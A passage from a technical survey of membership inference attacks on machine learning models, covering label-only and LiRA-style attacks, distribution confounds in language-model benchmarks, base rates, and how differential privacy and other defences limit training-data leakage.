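| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.698 | 0.629 | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 0.822 | 0.727 | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 0.784 | 0.672 | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30,000 | 0.832 | 0.719 | 0.2% |

Removing the misclassified images lowers the AUC by about 0.1, so those images did inflate the earlier results. The AUC is still well above 0.5, so distance carries some information about membership even when every prediction is right. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the attack hardly beats guessing. Rezaei and Liu were right to doubt that such an attack can reliably identify members, though they went too far in suggesting that distance is unrelated to membership. All four models had generalisation gaps of at least 18 points, so the result may not carry over to models that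 generalise as well as Rezaei and Liu's ResNet.

### Why raw distance misleads

Invented distances for the textbook X-ray (easy) and the unusual X-ray (hard) described earlier show how raw distance can mislead an attacker. A negative distance means the X-ray is on the wrong side of the boundary. Each distance varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| X-ray | In the training data? | Distance in the target model | Average distance in models trained without it | Average distance in models trained with it |
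|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | No | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Hard | Yes | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

An attacker who sees only the target model's distances would rank the easy X-ray as the likelier member. Any threshold low enough to detect the hard X-ray would also flag the easy one as a member. The last two columns reverse the ranking. If the distances follow normal distributions, the easy X-ray's distance of 4.0 is about equally likely whether or not the model trained on it (a ratio of 0.98), so it is almost no evidence of membership. The hard X-ray's distance of 1.0 is 90 times as likely if the model trained on it as if it did not.

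The difference between the last two columns is the record's boundary sensitivity, 0.1 for the easy X-ray and 1.5 for the hard one. Estimating it properly takes models trained without the record, as in LiRA. Xu considers that impractical for an attacker who sees only labels and proposes a substitute:

relative distance = the image's distance − the average distance of slightly shifted copies of it.

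The shifted copies were not in the training data, so their distances from the boundary should be roughly what the image's distance would be if the model had never seen it. If an image is easy to classify, its neighbours are too, so subtracting their distances from the image's own removes most of the extra distance that comes from being easy.

Xu also found that the usual search for the boundary is unreliable. When it started from one random point, the distance it found was more than 10% longer than the shortest found by any method for 93 of 200 images. A search towards several classes at once failed for only one image. The table shows the effect of each change on correctly classified images.

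| Measure | CIFAR-10 AUC | CIFAR-10 TPR at 1% FPR | CIFAR-100 AUC | CIFAR-100 TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance, usual search | 0.629 | 0.8% | 0.672 | 1.0% |
| Raw distance, better search | 0.638 | 1.2% | 0.681 | 1.4% |
| Relative distance, usual search | 0.665 | 1.8% | 0.729 | 0.2% |
| Relative distance, better search | 0.715 | 4.0% | 0.723 | 2.4% |

The correction helps only partly. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best version detected 1.4% of CIFAR-10 members, while LiRA detected 8.4% on a different CIFAR-10 model. Xu's test sets held about 1,000 images, roughly half of them members, so 1.4% is only about seven members.

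The correction's assumption is also doubtful, because a member can influence the boundary around its shifted copies too. In an experiment by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, training on shifted copies of 2,500 CIFAR-10 images raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened the confidence and distance attacks. But an attack that queried the shifted copies became stronger, because the model had learned to classify those copies as well as the original members. In such a model, subtracting the shifted copies' distances would remove some evidence of membership along with the effect of easiness.

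### Label-only attacks on other kinds of model

*Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends label-only attacks to models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules.

Language models are a harder case because they generate text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) compared older label-only attacks with attacks that use the probability a model assigns to each token (a word or part of one). In many tests, the label-only attacks scored between 0.50 and 0.55, close to guessing, while the probability-based attacks scored up to 0.83. The label-only attacks did reach 0.73 on some data.

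Newer methods use a different proxy for confidence. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes one that compares the meaning of the generated tokens with that of the real ones, because this similarity correlates with the probabilities that the attacker cannot see. The idea of recovering hidden scores from visible outputs therefore still applies to language models, but robustness to small changes has been a poor proxy for those scores.

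### Training for robustness can increase leakage

Robust training is a more direct test of whether pushing the boundary away from members increases leakage. It is meant to protect a model against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. At each training step, the most common method finds the most damaging small change to each training image and trains the model on the altered version, so the model has to give the right class throughout a small region around each image. Developers want this for all images, but training can enforce it only around members.

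Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*. The budget in the table is the largest change allowed to any pixel. For the ordinary model, the researchers used a budget of 8/255, which is about 3% of the full range of brightness. An image "resists" if the model still classifies it correctly after the most damaging change they could find within the budget.

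| Budget in training | Test accuracy | Members that resist | Non-members that resist | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 14.9 points |
| 2/255 | 93.7% | 99.99% | 82.2% | 33.1 points |
| 4/255 | 91.2% | 99.9% | 70.0% | 44.9 points |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 51.3 points |

An image resists if its distance from the boundary is greater than the budget, as far as the search can tell. The columns therefore compare the distances of members and non-members at one threshold. With a budget of 8/255, guessing "member" for every image that resists would give an advantage of 96.1 − 46.6 = 49.5 points. The best attack in the table achieved 51.3 points, confidence in the unaltered images gave 49.8, and the ordinary correctness rule would give under 13. In this model, an attacker who knows only whether an image resists therefore learns about as much about membership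 as one who sees the confidence score. In the ordinary model, the same threshold gives the attacker no information, because no image of either kind resists.

One can also describe this as overfitting, because the model is much more robust on its training images than on new ones. The gap in ordinary accuracy is too small to reveal the overfitting.

Song and colleagues also tested whether robust models depend more on individual records. They removed ten training images, one per class, retrained the model, and measured how much its confidence on each removed image changed. They did this six times, covering 60 images, and found larger changes in the robust model than in the ordinary one. This fits their explanation that robust training magnifies each record's influence, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of many models because each image was missing from only one retrained model. Some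 of the change could be random variation between training runs, which may be larger for robust models.

The same training method also left some classes of image far more exposed than others. One attack on the robust model used altered images aimed at each of the nine wrong classes, which carry information about the distance to every class's boundary. Its average accuracy was 78.7%, about two points higher than that of an attack using only one altered image, but accuracy ranged from 69% for automobiles to 91% for cats. The low figure for automobiles agrees with the earlier finding that CIFAR-10's automobile images leak less than average when the classes are equal in size.

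The attack advantage also rose on two other datasets, from 11.7 to as much as 52.1 points on a small set of faces and from 14.2 to 29.0 points on Fashion-MNIST. But three stricter methods, which train against a provable worst case, did not increase leakage on Fashion-MNIST. Those models fitted their training data poorly, with training accuracies of 75% to 90%, and attacks on them were 51% to 53% accurate, compared with 57% for attacks on the ordinary model.

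To check whether the poor fit was the reason, the researchers trained one of the strict methods on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which is easier to fit. Attack accuracy rose from 71.5% for the ordinary model to 78.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.75/255, then fell to 72.7% at 1.5/255, where the model could no longer guarantee the right class for a tenth of its training images. Robust training therefore increases leakage only when the model has enough capacity to fit the regions around its members.

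More recent work has concentrated on model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the training images. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that reconstruction success closely tracks robustness across recent defences and standard training methods. Standard evaluations had obscured this relationship by underestimating the leakage. When they adapted the attack to each model, leakage on a collection of faces was 1.16 to 6.59 times higher. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) argues that recent defences against inversion work by making models rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that small changes to an image can destroy.

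These results are consistent with those of Song and colleagues, but the mechanism may be different. A model that relies on robust features could reveal what a person's face looks like even if no single photograph of that person had much effect on its decision boundary.

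## Can differences in the data imitate membership leakage?

An attack's measured success depends on the non-members as well as the members. If the two groups come from different places or times, an attack can separate them using that difference, even if no single record affected the model much. This confound affects many published results, especially for language models.

### Recognising the source instead of the record

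Suppose hospital A trains a pneumonia model on its own patients. A researcher tests an attack on those patients' X-rays and on X-rays from hospital B, which uses a different scanner. The model learned from images made by A's scanner, so it tends to be more confident on any image from that scanner, even if the patient was not in the training data. An attack that treats high confidence as a sign of membership will pick out A's patients, and the researcher will count this as detecting members.

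Testing a third group, A's patients who were not in the training data, separates the two effects. The measured advantage is the sum of two differences:

advantage = (share of members flagged − share of A's other patients flagged) + (share of A's other patients flagged − share of B's patients flagged).

Only the first bracket depends on boundary sensitivity. The second measures how well the attack distinguishes A's patients from B's. If the attack flags 70% of members, 65% of A's other patients and 20% of B's patients, its advantage is 0.50, but only 0.05 of that comes from membership.

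### Hospitals, schools and a census

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on real data in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*. In their version of the membership game, the challenger picks one of several sources at random and trains a model on records from it. The attacker then receives either a member or a record from a different source. As a control, they pooled the members and non-members and split them again at random.

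The target models were small neural networks, some trained with differential privacy. The attacks were standard and had no information about the sources.

| Members | Non-members | Advantage compared with shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from one of four hospitals | Patients from the other three | Significantly higher |
| Pupils at one Portuguese school | Pupils at another | Higher |
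| Hospital stays in one Texas health region | Stays in other regions | Modestly higher, though large relative to the control |
| People in one extract from the 1994 US census | People in another extract | Considerably higher for every attack |
| One cluster of the Adult records | A dissimilar cluster | Close to 1 with weak or no privacy protection |

The last split is artificial, because an algorithm chose the clusters to be as different as possible. The census result is more worrying because both extracts describe the same country in the same year, and different research teams had merely prepared them differently.

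In another experiment, Humphries and colleagues varied the share of men in the training data, deleted the gender column, and used equal numbers of men and women as non-members. Training only on women with a very strict privacy setting (ε = 0.01) gave the attack about the same advantage as training on a balanced group with no privacy protection. When at least three quarters of the members were men, the advantage could fall below zero. Women's income class was easier to predict in this dataset, so the non-members could have a lower loss than the members. The attack's advantage therefore largely reflected how easy each group was to classify.

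The models were also about as accurate on new people drawn with the same gender mix as they were on the members. This suggests most of the extra advantage came from the second bracket. A hospital that tested its model only on its own patients would see almost no generalisation gap and could miss the problem.

These results matter for privacy guarantees that assume independent records. Humphries and colleagues prove that, when the records are independent, differential privacy limits any attack's advantage to

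(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1),

leaving out a tiny allowance for failure. At ε = 1 the limit is 0.46, yet the attacks on the Adult clusters came close to 1 at that setting.

The limit fails because differential privacy restricts the effect of exchanging one record. In the game with several sources, a non-member comes from a source that the challenger did not use, so the training sets being compared may differ in all n records. Applying the guarantee n times allows the probability of a particular model to change by a factor of up to e^(nε). With 10,000 records and ε = 0.01, that factor is e^100, which is too large to be a useful limit.

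Humphries and colleagues stress that this is not a flaw in differential privacy. One patient's decision to contribute her record still has little effect on the model, which would reveal what hospital A's patients have in common even without her record.

They argue that their game is more realistic than the usual one because real non-members often come from a different source than the members. The challenger also keeps the source secret, so their attacker has to learn it from the model. The model does leak information this way, but about the group rather than individual members. An attacker who already knows which hospital trained the model learns nothing from having the source confirmed.

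### Rules that never query the model

In many tests on language models, an attacker can tell members from non-members without using the model. Developers train these models on huge collections of web text, and they often keep the collection secret or set aside no comparable text. Researchers therefore have to assemble non-members afterwards, most easily from text written after the model's training. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023.

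Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight membership inference benchmarks with "blind" rules, which use only the text and never query a model. These rules beat the best published attack on all eight.

| Members / non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages, before 2017 / after 2022 (WikiMIA) | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
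| Books memorised by GPT-3 / books published from 2023 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Older / newer Wikipedia articles | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Preprints, before July 2020 / August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Preprints, before March 2023 / March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Preprints, February 2023 / March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Image captions, English / translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
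| Project Gutenberg books, with non-members collected separately | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of the rules are very simple. On WikiMIA, guessing "member" whenever the latest date in the text is before 2023 detects 52.3% of members at an FPR of 5%. A classifier based on word counts reaches the 94.7% in the table. For the preprints from before March 2023, the rule flags any article that cites only work from before 2022, and it flagged no non-members.

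Even a one-month gap produces detectable differences. Preprints from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain the term "GPT-4" or a phrase from a conference template.

Matching the groups on average does not solve the problem. The caption benchmark used captions selected to be hard for a classifier to separate, but a few unusual characters still identified some members. An attack needs only a few such records to score well at a low FPR.

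The comparison is sometimes uneven, because Das and colleagues built most of the blind rules using labelled members and non-members, which only some of the published attacks had. In three rows, the margin is also under one percentage point. A blind rule's success does not prove that a published attack relies on the same clues, but it means the attack's score on that benchmark is not evidence of leakage.

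Das and colleagues recommend testing on text that developers divided at random before training, such as the Pile, a public collection. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that cleaning the text after a random division can still introduce differences between the training and held-out sets. MIMIR, a benchmark built on the Pile, removes any held-out text that overlaps too much with the training text. Differences also arise when developers remove duplicates from the training set but not from the held-out set. If a rare document has two copies, only one remains when both land in the training set, but both remain when they land in the held-out set. They cite a finding that word counts alone can reach an AUC of 0.86 on some of these splits.

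### Boundary sensitivity in a language model

A language model acts as a classifier at every position in a text, with one class per possible token. A decision boundary lies wherever the most probable next token changes. The loss on a text is the average, over its positions, of −log(probability of the actual next token). A text's boundary sensitivity is how much training on it changes these probabilities.

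Much of the change that training causes leaves the model's top predictions the same. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses this to attack fine-tuned models by comparing each one with the original model. Both models usually give a high probability to the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts correctly, so those tokens are weak evidence of membership. But training on a text also raises the right token's probability in places where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is still wrong.

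Suppose training raises one token's probability from 2% to 6% and another's from 95% to 97%. The loss falls by 1.1 at the first position and by only 0.02 at the second. The same pattern appeared in logistic regression, where a record's effect on the model was proportional to 1 − p. This pattern may also help explain why label-only attacks on language models do so poorly, since the evidence is often in tokens that the model does not choose.

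### Strong attacks on randomly divided text

To rule out differences between sources, researchers can train their own language models on random halves of one collection. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (an earlier title of the study that found no steady trend with dataset size). They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on C4, a collection of web text. The largest training sets held 50 million texts. They then ran LiRA with 128 shadow models, using the loss on each text as the score.

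The table shows the AUC for models trained for one pass over their data, with about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for using compute efficiently.

| Weights (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

Language models therefore leak a little membership information when differences in the data cannot imitate leakage. Every AUC is below 0.76, the value for a single record with d = 1. The AUCs do not change steadily with model size, but this irregularity may have little to do with size. Two set-ups for the 140-million-weight model, with different learning rates, gave AUCs of about 0.57 and 0.68 after one pass. When models of all sizes trained on the same 8.3 million texts, with 16 repetitions each, the TPR rose steadily with size.

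Repeating the training data increased the leakage. A 44-million-weight model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. The AUC of a 140-million-weight model rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes.

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether the attack classifies a text the same way when the model is retrained. They trained 127 models with 302 million weights on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of the texts. The AUC was stable, at 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007, but the classifications of many individual texts changed between models. At an FPR of 2%, the results for about 18% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, meaning that the attack flagged them as members in roughly 41% to 59% of the models.

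The conclusion by Hayes and colleagues that the attack gives no reliable knowledge about these texts seems too strong. Only about 0.03% of non-members had such unstable verdicts. If the attack flags a text half the time when it is a member and 2% of the time when it is not, a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 25. The 2% is an average, so the rate for a particular text could be higher. The instability mainly means that an attacker with only one model will miss such a member about half the time.

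Texts used near the end of training were easier to detect, so the order of training may be part of the reason. Longer texts were also easier to detect. But the model was unlikely to reproduce even the texts that were easiest to detect. Among the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest on a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Given the first 50 tokens of each text, the model had at most about a 0.7% chance of producing the next 50 exactly.

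### Cheaper attacks on matched text

Most attackers cannot train 128 shadow models, so most published attacks on language models use none. Wang and colleagues tested six of these attacks on a fair comparison that needs no new training. They used a version of the Pythia model saved partway through training. The texts it had already been trained on served as members, and texts that came later in the training order served as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the texts, both groups come from the same distribution.

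Blind rules had AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505. The attacks did no better, at 0.487 to 0.513, on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.013, so the test could have missed a small leak.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, found some leakage with a different design. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with 1 to 32 billion weights whose developers published all the training data. They matched members and non-members on word frequencies and, where possible, on date and quality. They discarded any non-member with at least 20% of its 13-token sequences in the training data. A blind word-count classifier then had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52.

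The best of 15 attacks that need no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.68. It was one of the simplest, comparing the model's loss on a text with how much a standard program can compress it. This corrects for texts that are easy for any model to predict. Attacks trained on labelled examples did no better, and they got worse when tested on a new type of text.

Results varied widely between types of data. Among the more effective attacks, the mean AUC was 0.86 on three sets of purpose-built maths problems and 0.59 on everything else. The subject matter does not explain this gap, because the AUC was only 0.57 on mathematical text from the web. Repetition does not explain it either, because web pages that appeared nine times in the training data were less exposed than maths problems that appeared 1.5 times on average. Shi and colleagues do not identify the cause. Their blind test also checks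 only word frequencies, so other differences between members and non-members could remain.

They then repeated the tests with members chosen at random, without matching, and the AUC changed by as much as 0.42. On mathematical web pages, it rose by 0.29 for the simple loss attack but fell by 0.31 for the compression attack. A mismatch between members and non-members can therefore hide leakage as well as imitate it.

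### How many accusations would be right?

Even a fair test usually has equal numbers of members and non-members, whereas an attacker may be searching for a few members among many non-members. Suppose 1% of 10,000 candidates are members, and an attack has a TPR of 10% at an FPR of 1%. It flags 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only 10 of the 109 flagged candidates, about 9%, are members.

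In general, if a share p of the candidates are members,

share of accusations that are right = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

For 95% of accusations to be right, the TPR must be at least 171 times the FPR when one candidate in ten is a member, and at least 1,881 times the FPR when one in a hundred is. In the second case, an attack with an FPR of 0.1% cannot reach 95% even if it detects every member.

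In their critical review, Jebreel and colleagues applied the 95% requirement, with one candidate in ten being a member, to 61 published combinations of attack and dataset for classifiers. They also checked whether the target models resembled ones that somebody might use in practice.

| Condition | Combinations that meet it | Combinations assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation gap of at most 10 points | 10 | 37 |
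| Test accuracy within 5% of the best known | 12 | 50 |
| Both of the above | 7 | 37 |
| At least 95% of accusations right | 16 | 61 |

They judged that 8 of the 13 attacks needed more resources than a realistic attacker would have. No attack met all the conditions, and only combinations using MNIST's handwritten digits met all but one. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2023), in *SoK*, likewise found that most attacks had high reported success only on overfitted models. In their own tests, even giving the attacker part of the membership list did not help much against models that generalised well.

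The review is good evidence that researchers have mostly tested attacks under favourable conditions. It is weaker evidence that attacks fail under realistic ones, since many combinations missed the review's criteria because of the model the researchers chose. For example, RMIA on CIFAR-10 detected 2.1% of members with no false positives, and the target's generalisation gap was only 7.5 points. This combination failed the accuracy criterion because the model scored 92.4%, about two points below the cut-off. It also failed the computation criterion, which treats two extra models as too demanding however small they are.

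Jebreel and colleagues also argue that membership inference is close to harmless in principle. If the training data cover only part of a population, an attacker cannot be sure of a person's hidden attributes, because someone else may share the known ones. If the data cover everybody, membership is not a secret. This argument concerns attributes that the attacker tries to infer from a matching record. They acknowledge that it does not apply where membership itself reveals a diagnosis.

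The right base rate also depends on what the attacker already knows. In the example above, a flag multiplies the odds of membership by ten, which raises a 1% chance to only 9%. But if the attacker knows that the person was a patient at hospital A and that half of A's patients were in the training data, the same flag raises the chance from 50% to 91%.

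## Does making a model less sensitive to single records reduce leakage?

Defences against membership inference can be used to test why records leak. If records leak because each one changes the model, attacks should fail when the training method limits how much one record can change it. A defence that only hides the model's outputs should fail once the attacker finds another way to detect the change. These tests are hard to interpret because most methods of limiting a single record's effect also make the model learn less overall, which can itself reduce leakage.

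### The limit set by differential privacy

A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in S] + δ.

A smaller ε means that one record can change the outcome less. δ is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001. A limit on every attack follows directly, as *DIME* (2026) shows in a short proof:

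1. Choose any record and any attack, and let S be the set of trained models on which the attack guesses "member".
2. Let D contain the record, and let D′ be the same dataset without it. The probability that training produces a model in S is then the TPR for D and the FPR for D′, so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

The same reasoning applies to "non-member" guesses, with D and D′ exchanged, and gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ. If δ is 0, the advantage is largest when both limits hold with equality. The FPR is then 1/(1 + e^ε) and the TPR is e^ε/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 1 these are 26.9% and 73.1%, and their difference is 0.46, the limit from the formula Humphries and colleagues proved.

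| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest TPR at FPR 0.1% | Highest advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 |

An ordinary record with d = 1 has a TPR of about 2% at that FPR, so a guarantee of ε = 2 would rule out that much leakage, while ε = 8 would rule out almost nothing.

Differential privacy's limit on leakage holds for every record in every dataset, even if the attacker knows all the other records. Tobaben and colleagues point out that LiRA, by contrast, assumes the attacker knows only the data distribution. A successful attack therefore gives a lower bound on the leakage, and differential privacy gives an upper bound.

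### How DP-SGD limits each record

The standard way to train a network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch, in which every record has the same small chance of being included.
2. Compute each record's gradient separately. If it is longer than a fixed length C, shrink it to C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random normal noise with standard deviation σC to every component of the sum.
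4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.

With C = 1, a typical record whose gradient has length 0.5 keeps its full effect, while an odd one with length 20 loses 95% of it. Clipping limits the numerator of d, and noise increases the denominator. A record can move the sum by at most C, so an attacker who sees one noisy sum and knows the rest of the batch has a d of at most 1/σ. If the record took part in all T steps, d could reach √T/σ, which is 1 after 100 steps with σ = 10. Random batches reduce d because each record is absent from most steps.

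Training with differential privacy lowers accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites a best accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10 at ε ≈ 1. Exceeding 80% took an ε of about 8, while ordinary training reaches more than 99%. The 2019 experiments on unbalanced data showed that small classes can lose the most accuracy.

### Measured leakage under private training

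In *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, De Carvalho Bertoli (2026) attacked models from an exercise run by NIST, the US standards agency. Four simulated organisations had each trained a network to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants, using far fewer plants than variants. One attack combined the outputs of seven attack models with the loss, and the other was a simplified LiRA. The table shows how many of one organisation's 13 known members each attack detected at an FPR of at most 1%. The accuracies come from a separate simulation of the joint training, where guessing would be about 25% accurate.

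| Guarantee | Combined attack | Simplified LiRA | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 | about 93% |
| ε = 200 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 80% to 85% |
| ε = 10 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 16% to 47% |

The result at ε = 10 is weak evidence about the cause of leakage, because training with that much noise barely worked. Khalil and colleagues' private CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy fell to 60%, has the same problem. The result at ε = 200 is more useful because the model still worked, but it involves only 13 members. The unprotected networks also used a different optimiser and type of normalisation, so noise and clipping were not the only differences.

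*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) varied the noise while holding the clipping length fixed. When σ reached 1, which corresponds to an ε of about 6 to 9, LiRA and three other attacks all performed close to random guessing, although the formal limit at that ε would allow nearly perfect attacks.

Modi and colleagues found a similar gap by auditing, or estimating ε from the success of an attack. They trained 200 models with an artificial record, called a canary, in the training data and 200 without it, all with a guarantee of ε = 10. They then calculated the smallest ε consistent with how well an attack separated the two groups.

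| Canary | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.47 |
| Image altered to mislead the model | 3.03 | 1.14 |
| Image built along the direction in which the data vary least | 3.46 | 2.93 |

The last canary has the greatest Mahalanobis distance from the mean possible for its length. It also leaked the most, which agrees with the theory for averages and linear regression. However, the estimates are rough because they extrapolate from a fitted curve, which can overstate the leakage. Without the extrapolation, the last canary still had a higher estimated ε than the mislabelled one, at 1.05 versus 0.81 on MNIST and 0.77 versus 0.07 on CIFAR-10. But that calculation can understate the leakage, because with 400 models it cannot give an ε above about 4.2, even if the attack never makes a mistake.

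### Why loose guarantees often resist attacks

Part of the gap arises because the usual calculation of ε for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who observes the model after every training step, while most attackers see only the finished model.

Leakage also depends on the attacker's knowledge and the data. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a weaker guarantee than differential privacy, for an attacker who knows a pool of records but not which half of them the training set contains. Under this guarantee, as under ordinary differential privacy, the attack's accuracy is at most 1/(1 + e^−ε).

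They calculated this practical ε for a simple private method that picks a centre for six numbers at random from ten candidates, favouring those close to the data. In one case the formal ε was 28.5, which gives no useful guarantee. For that pool of numbers, the practical ε was only 5 against an attacker who knew all the other records, because the data were far from the worst case. It fell to 2.14 against an attacker who knew only the pool. Such an attacker could still reach 89% accuracy, so the protection is modest.

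The practical ε also depended on the spread of the data, as Truex and colleagues expected. It was close to zero when the numbers were nearly identical and rose as they spread out. The private method adds a fixed amount of randomness, so spread matters here as it does for an average with added noise. The calculation uses only six numbers and is far simpler than a neural network, but it isolates the effect of the data distribution, which few experiments do.

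A model that resists the attacks tried so far may still be vulnerable to others. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested an attack that uses the model's weights and concluded that developers cannot take the benefits of a large ε for granted. The stated ε may also be wrong. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) audited four implementations, including the one in Meta's Opacus library, and found more leakage than the reported guarantees allow. Modi and colleagues note that developers commonly shuffle the data into batches but report the ε for batches drawn independently at random, which could contribute to such errors.

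### Hiding the outputs

A defence called HAMP protects mainly by masking the model's confidence. During training, it discourages confident predictions. When someone queries the trained model, HAMP replaces the confidence scores with those the model gives a random noise image, rearranged to keep the classes in their original order. The predicted class stays the same, but the scores no longer show how confident the model was.

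Aerni and colleagues ran LiRA against the HAMP defense and detected 2.1% of CIFAR-10 members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They then ran a label-only attack, which detected almost three times as many. It queried 18 flipped and shifted copies of each image, noted which ones the model classified correctly, and used shadow models to learn which patterns indicate membership. Like MemGuard, HAMP left the decision boundary dependent on each record.

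The masking gave some protection. On mislabelled images, an attack that could see the unmasked scores detected more than twice as many members as the label-only attack. Aerni and colleagues suspect that a more computationally intensive label-only attack would detect as many.

### Testing defences on the most exposed records

HAMP was one of five defences in their study, all without formal guarantees. The others change the training more deeply:

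- **RelaxLoss** stops the training loss from falling below a set level, by reversing the gradient step when it does.
- **SELENA** trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns to imitate their predictions, using for each record only the models that did not train on it.
- **Self-supervised learning** trains most of the network on images without their labels, then fits a last layer with labels.
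- **Data-free distillation** trains one model on the private data and a second one to imitate it on synthetic images.

Aerni and colleagues tuned the defences to keep at least 88% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. For each defence, they trained 64 models on the same 49,500 images and added each of 500 test records to the training data of a random half of the models. They first ran the attack with ordinary images as the test records, then replaced these with canaries designed to be as exposed as the worst-protected real image.

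The measured leakage depended on the choice of canary. Across the 20,000 undefended models, the TPR was 99.9% for the worst-protected image but only 63% for the 500 most exposed ordinary images combined. A set of 500 randomly mislabelled images came close to the worst case. The canaries for SELENA were mislabelled images with near-duplicates in the data, and those for self-supervised learning were pictures from a different collection.

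They compared the defences with DP-SGD tuned for accuracy, with so little noise that its privacy guarantees were meaningless. All TPRs are at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Training method | Test accuracy | TPR, ordinary images | TPR, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
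| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 3,600 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 180 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 1.1 billion | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

Data-free distillation seemed the safest of the five on ordinary images, but its canaries were among the most exposed. Its final model was never trained on private images, so the leaked information must have passed through the first model's predictions.

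SELENA failed in a similar way. Querying its 25 models about a mislabelled image reveals nothing, because SELENA predicts the image's label using only models that did not train on it. But some of the models used for a near-duplicate did train on the mislabelled image, and their predictions pass its wrong label on to the final model. The TPR was 52.7% because the duplicate was present only about half the time, and it rose to 99.7% when the duplicate was always present. Blocking a record's effect on its own prediction is therefore not enough to prevent leakage if the record still changes predictions for similar images.

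The rows at about 88% accuracy are the best evidence here that sensitivity causes leakage. In these rows, DP-SGD exposed 2.7% of canaries, while the other methods exposed at least ten times as many. A general failure to learn cannot explain this difference, because all these models classify new images about equally well. DP-SGD protected the outliers by limiting each record's influence on training.

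The comparison has weaknesses. The DP-SGD models also trained on several altered copies of each image and averaged their weights over time. In the version with 91.1% accuracy, σ was only 0.00625 and training lasted 16 passes, so clipping and short training may have reduced leakage more than the noise did. Aerni and colleagues also adapted their attacks to HAMP and self-supervised learning but had no attack designed for DP-SGD.

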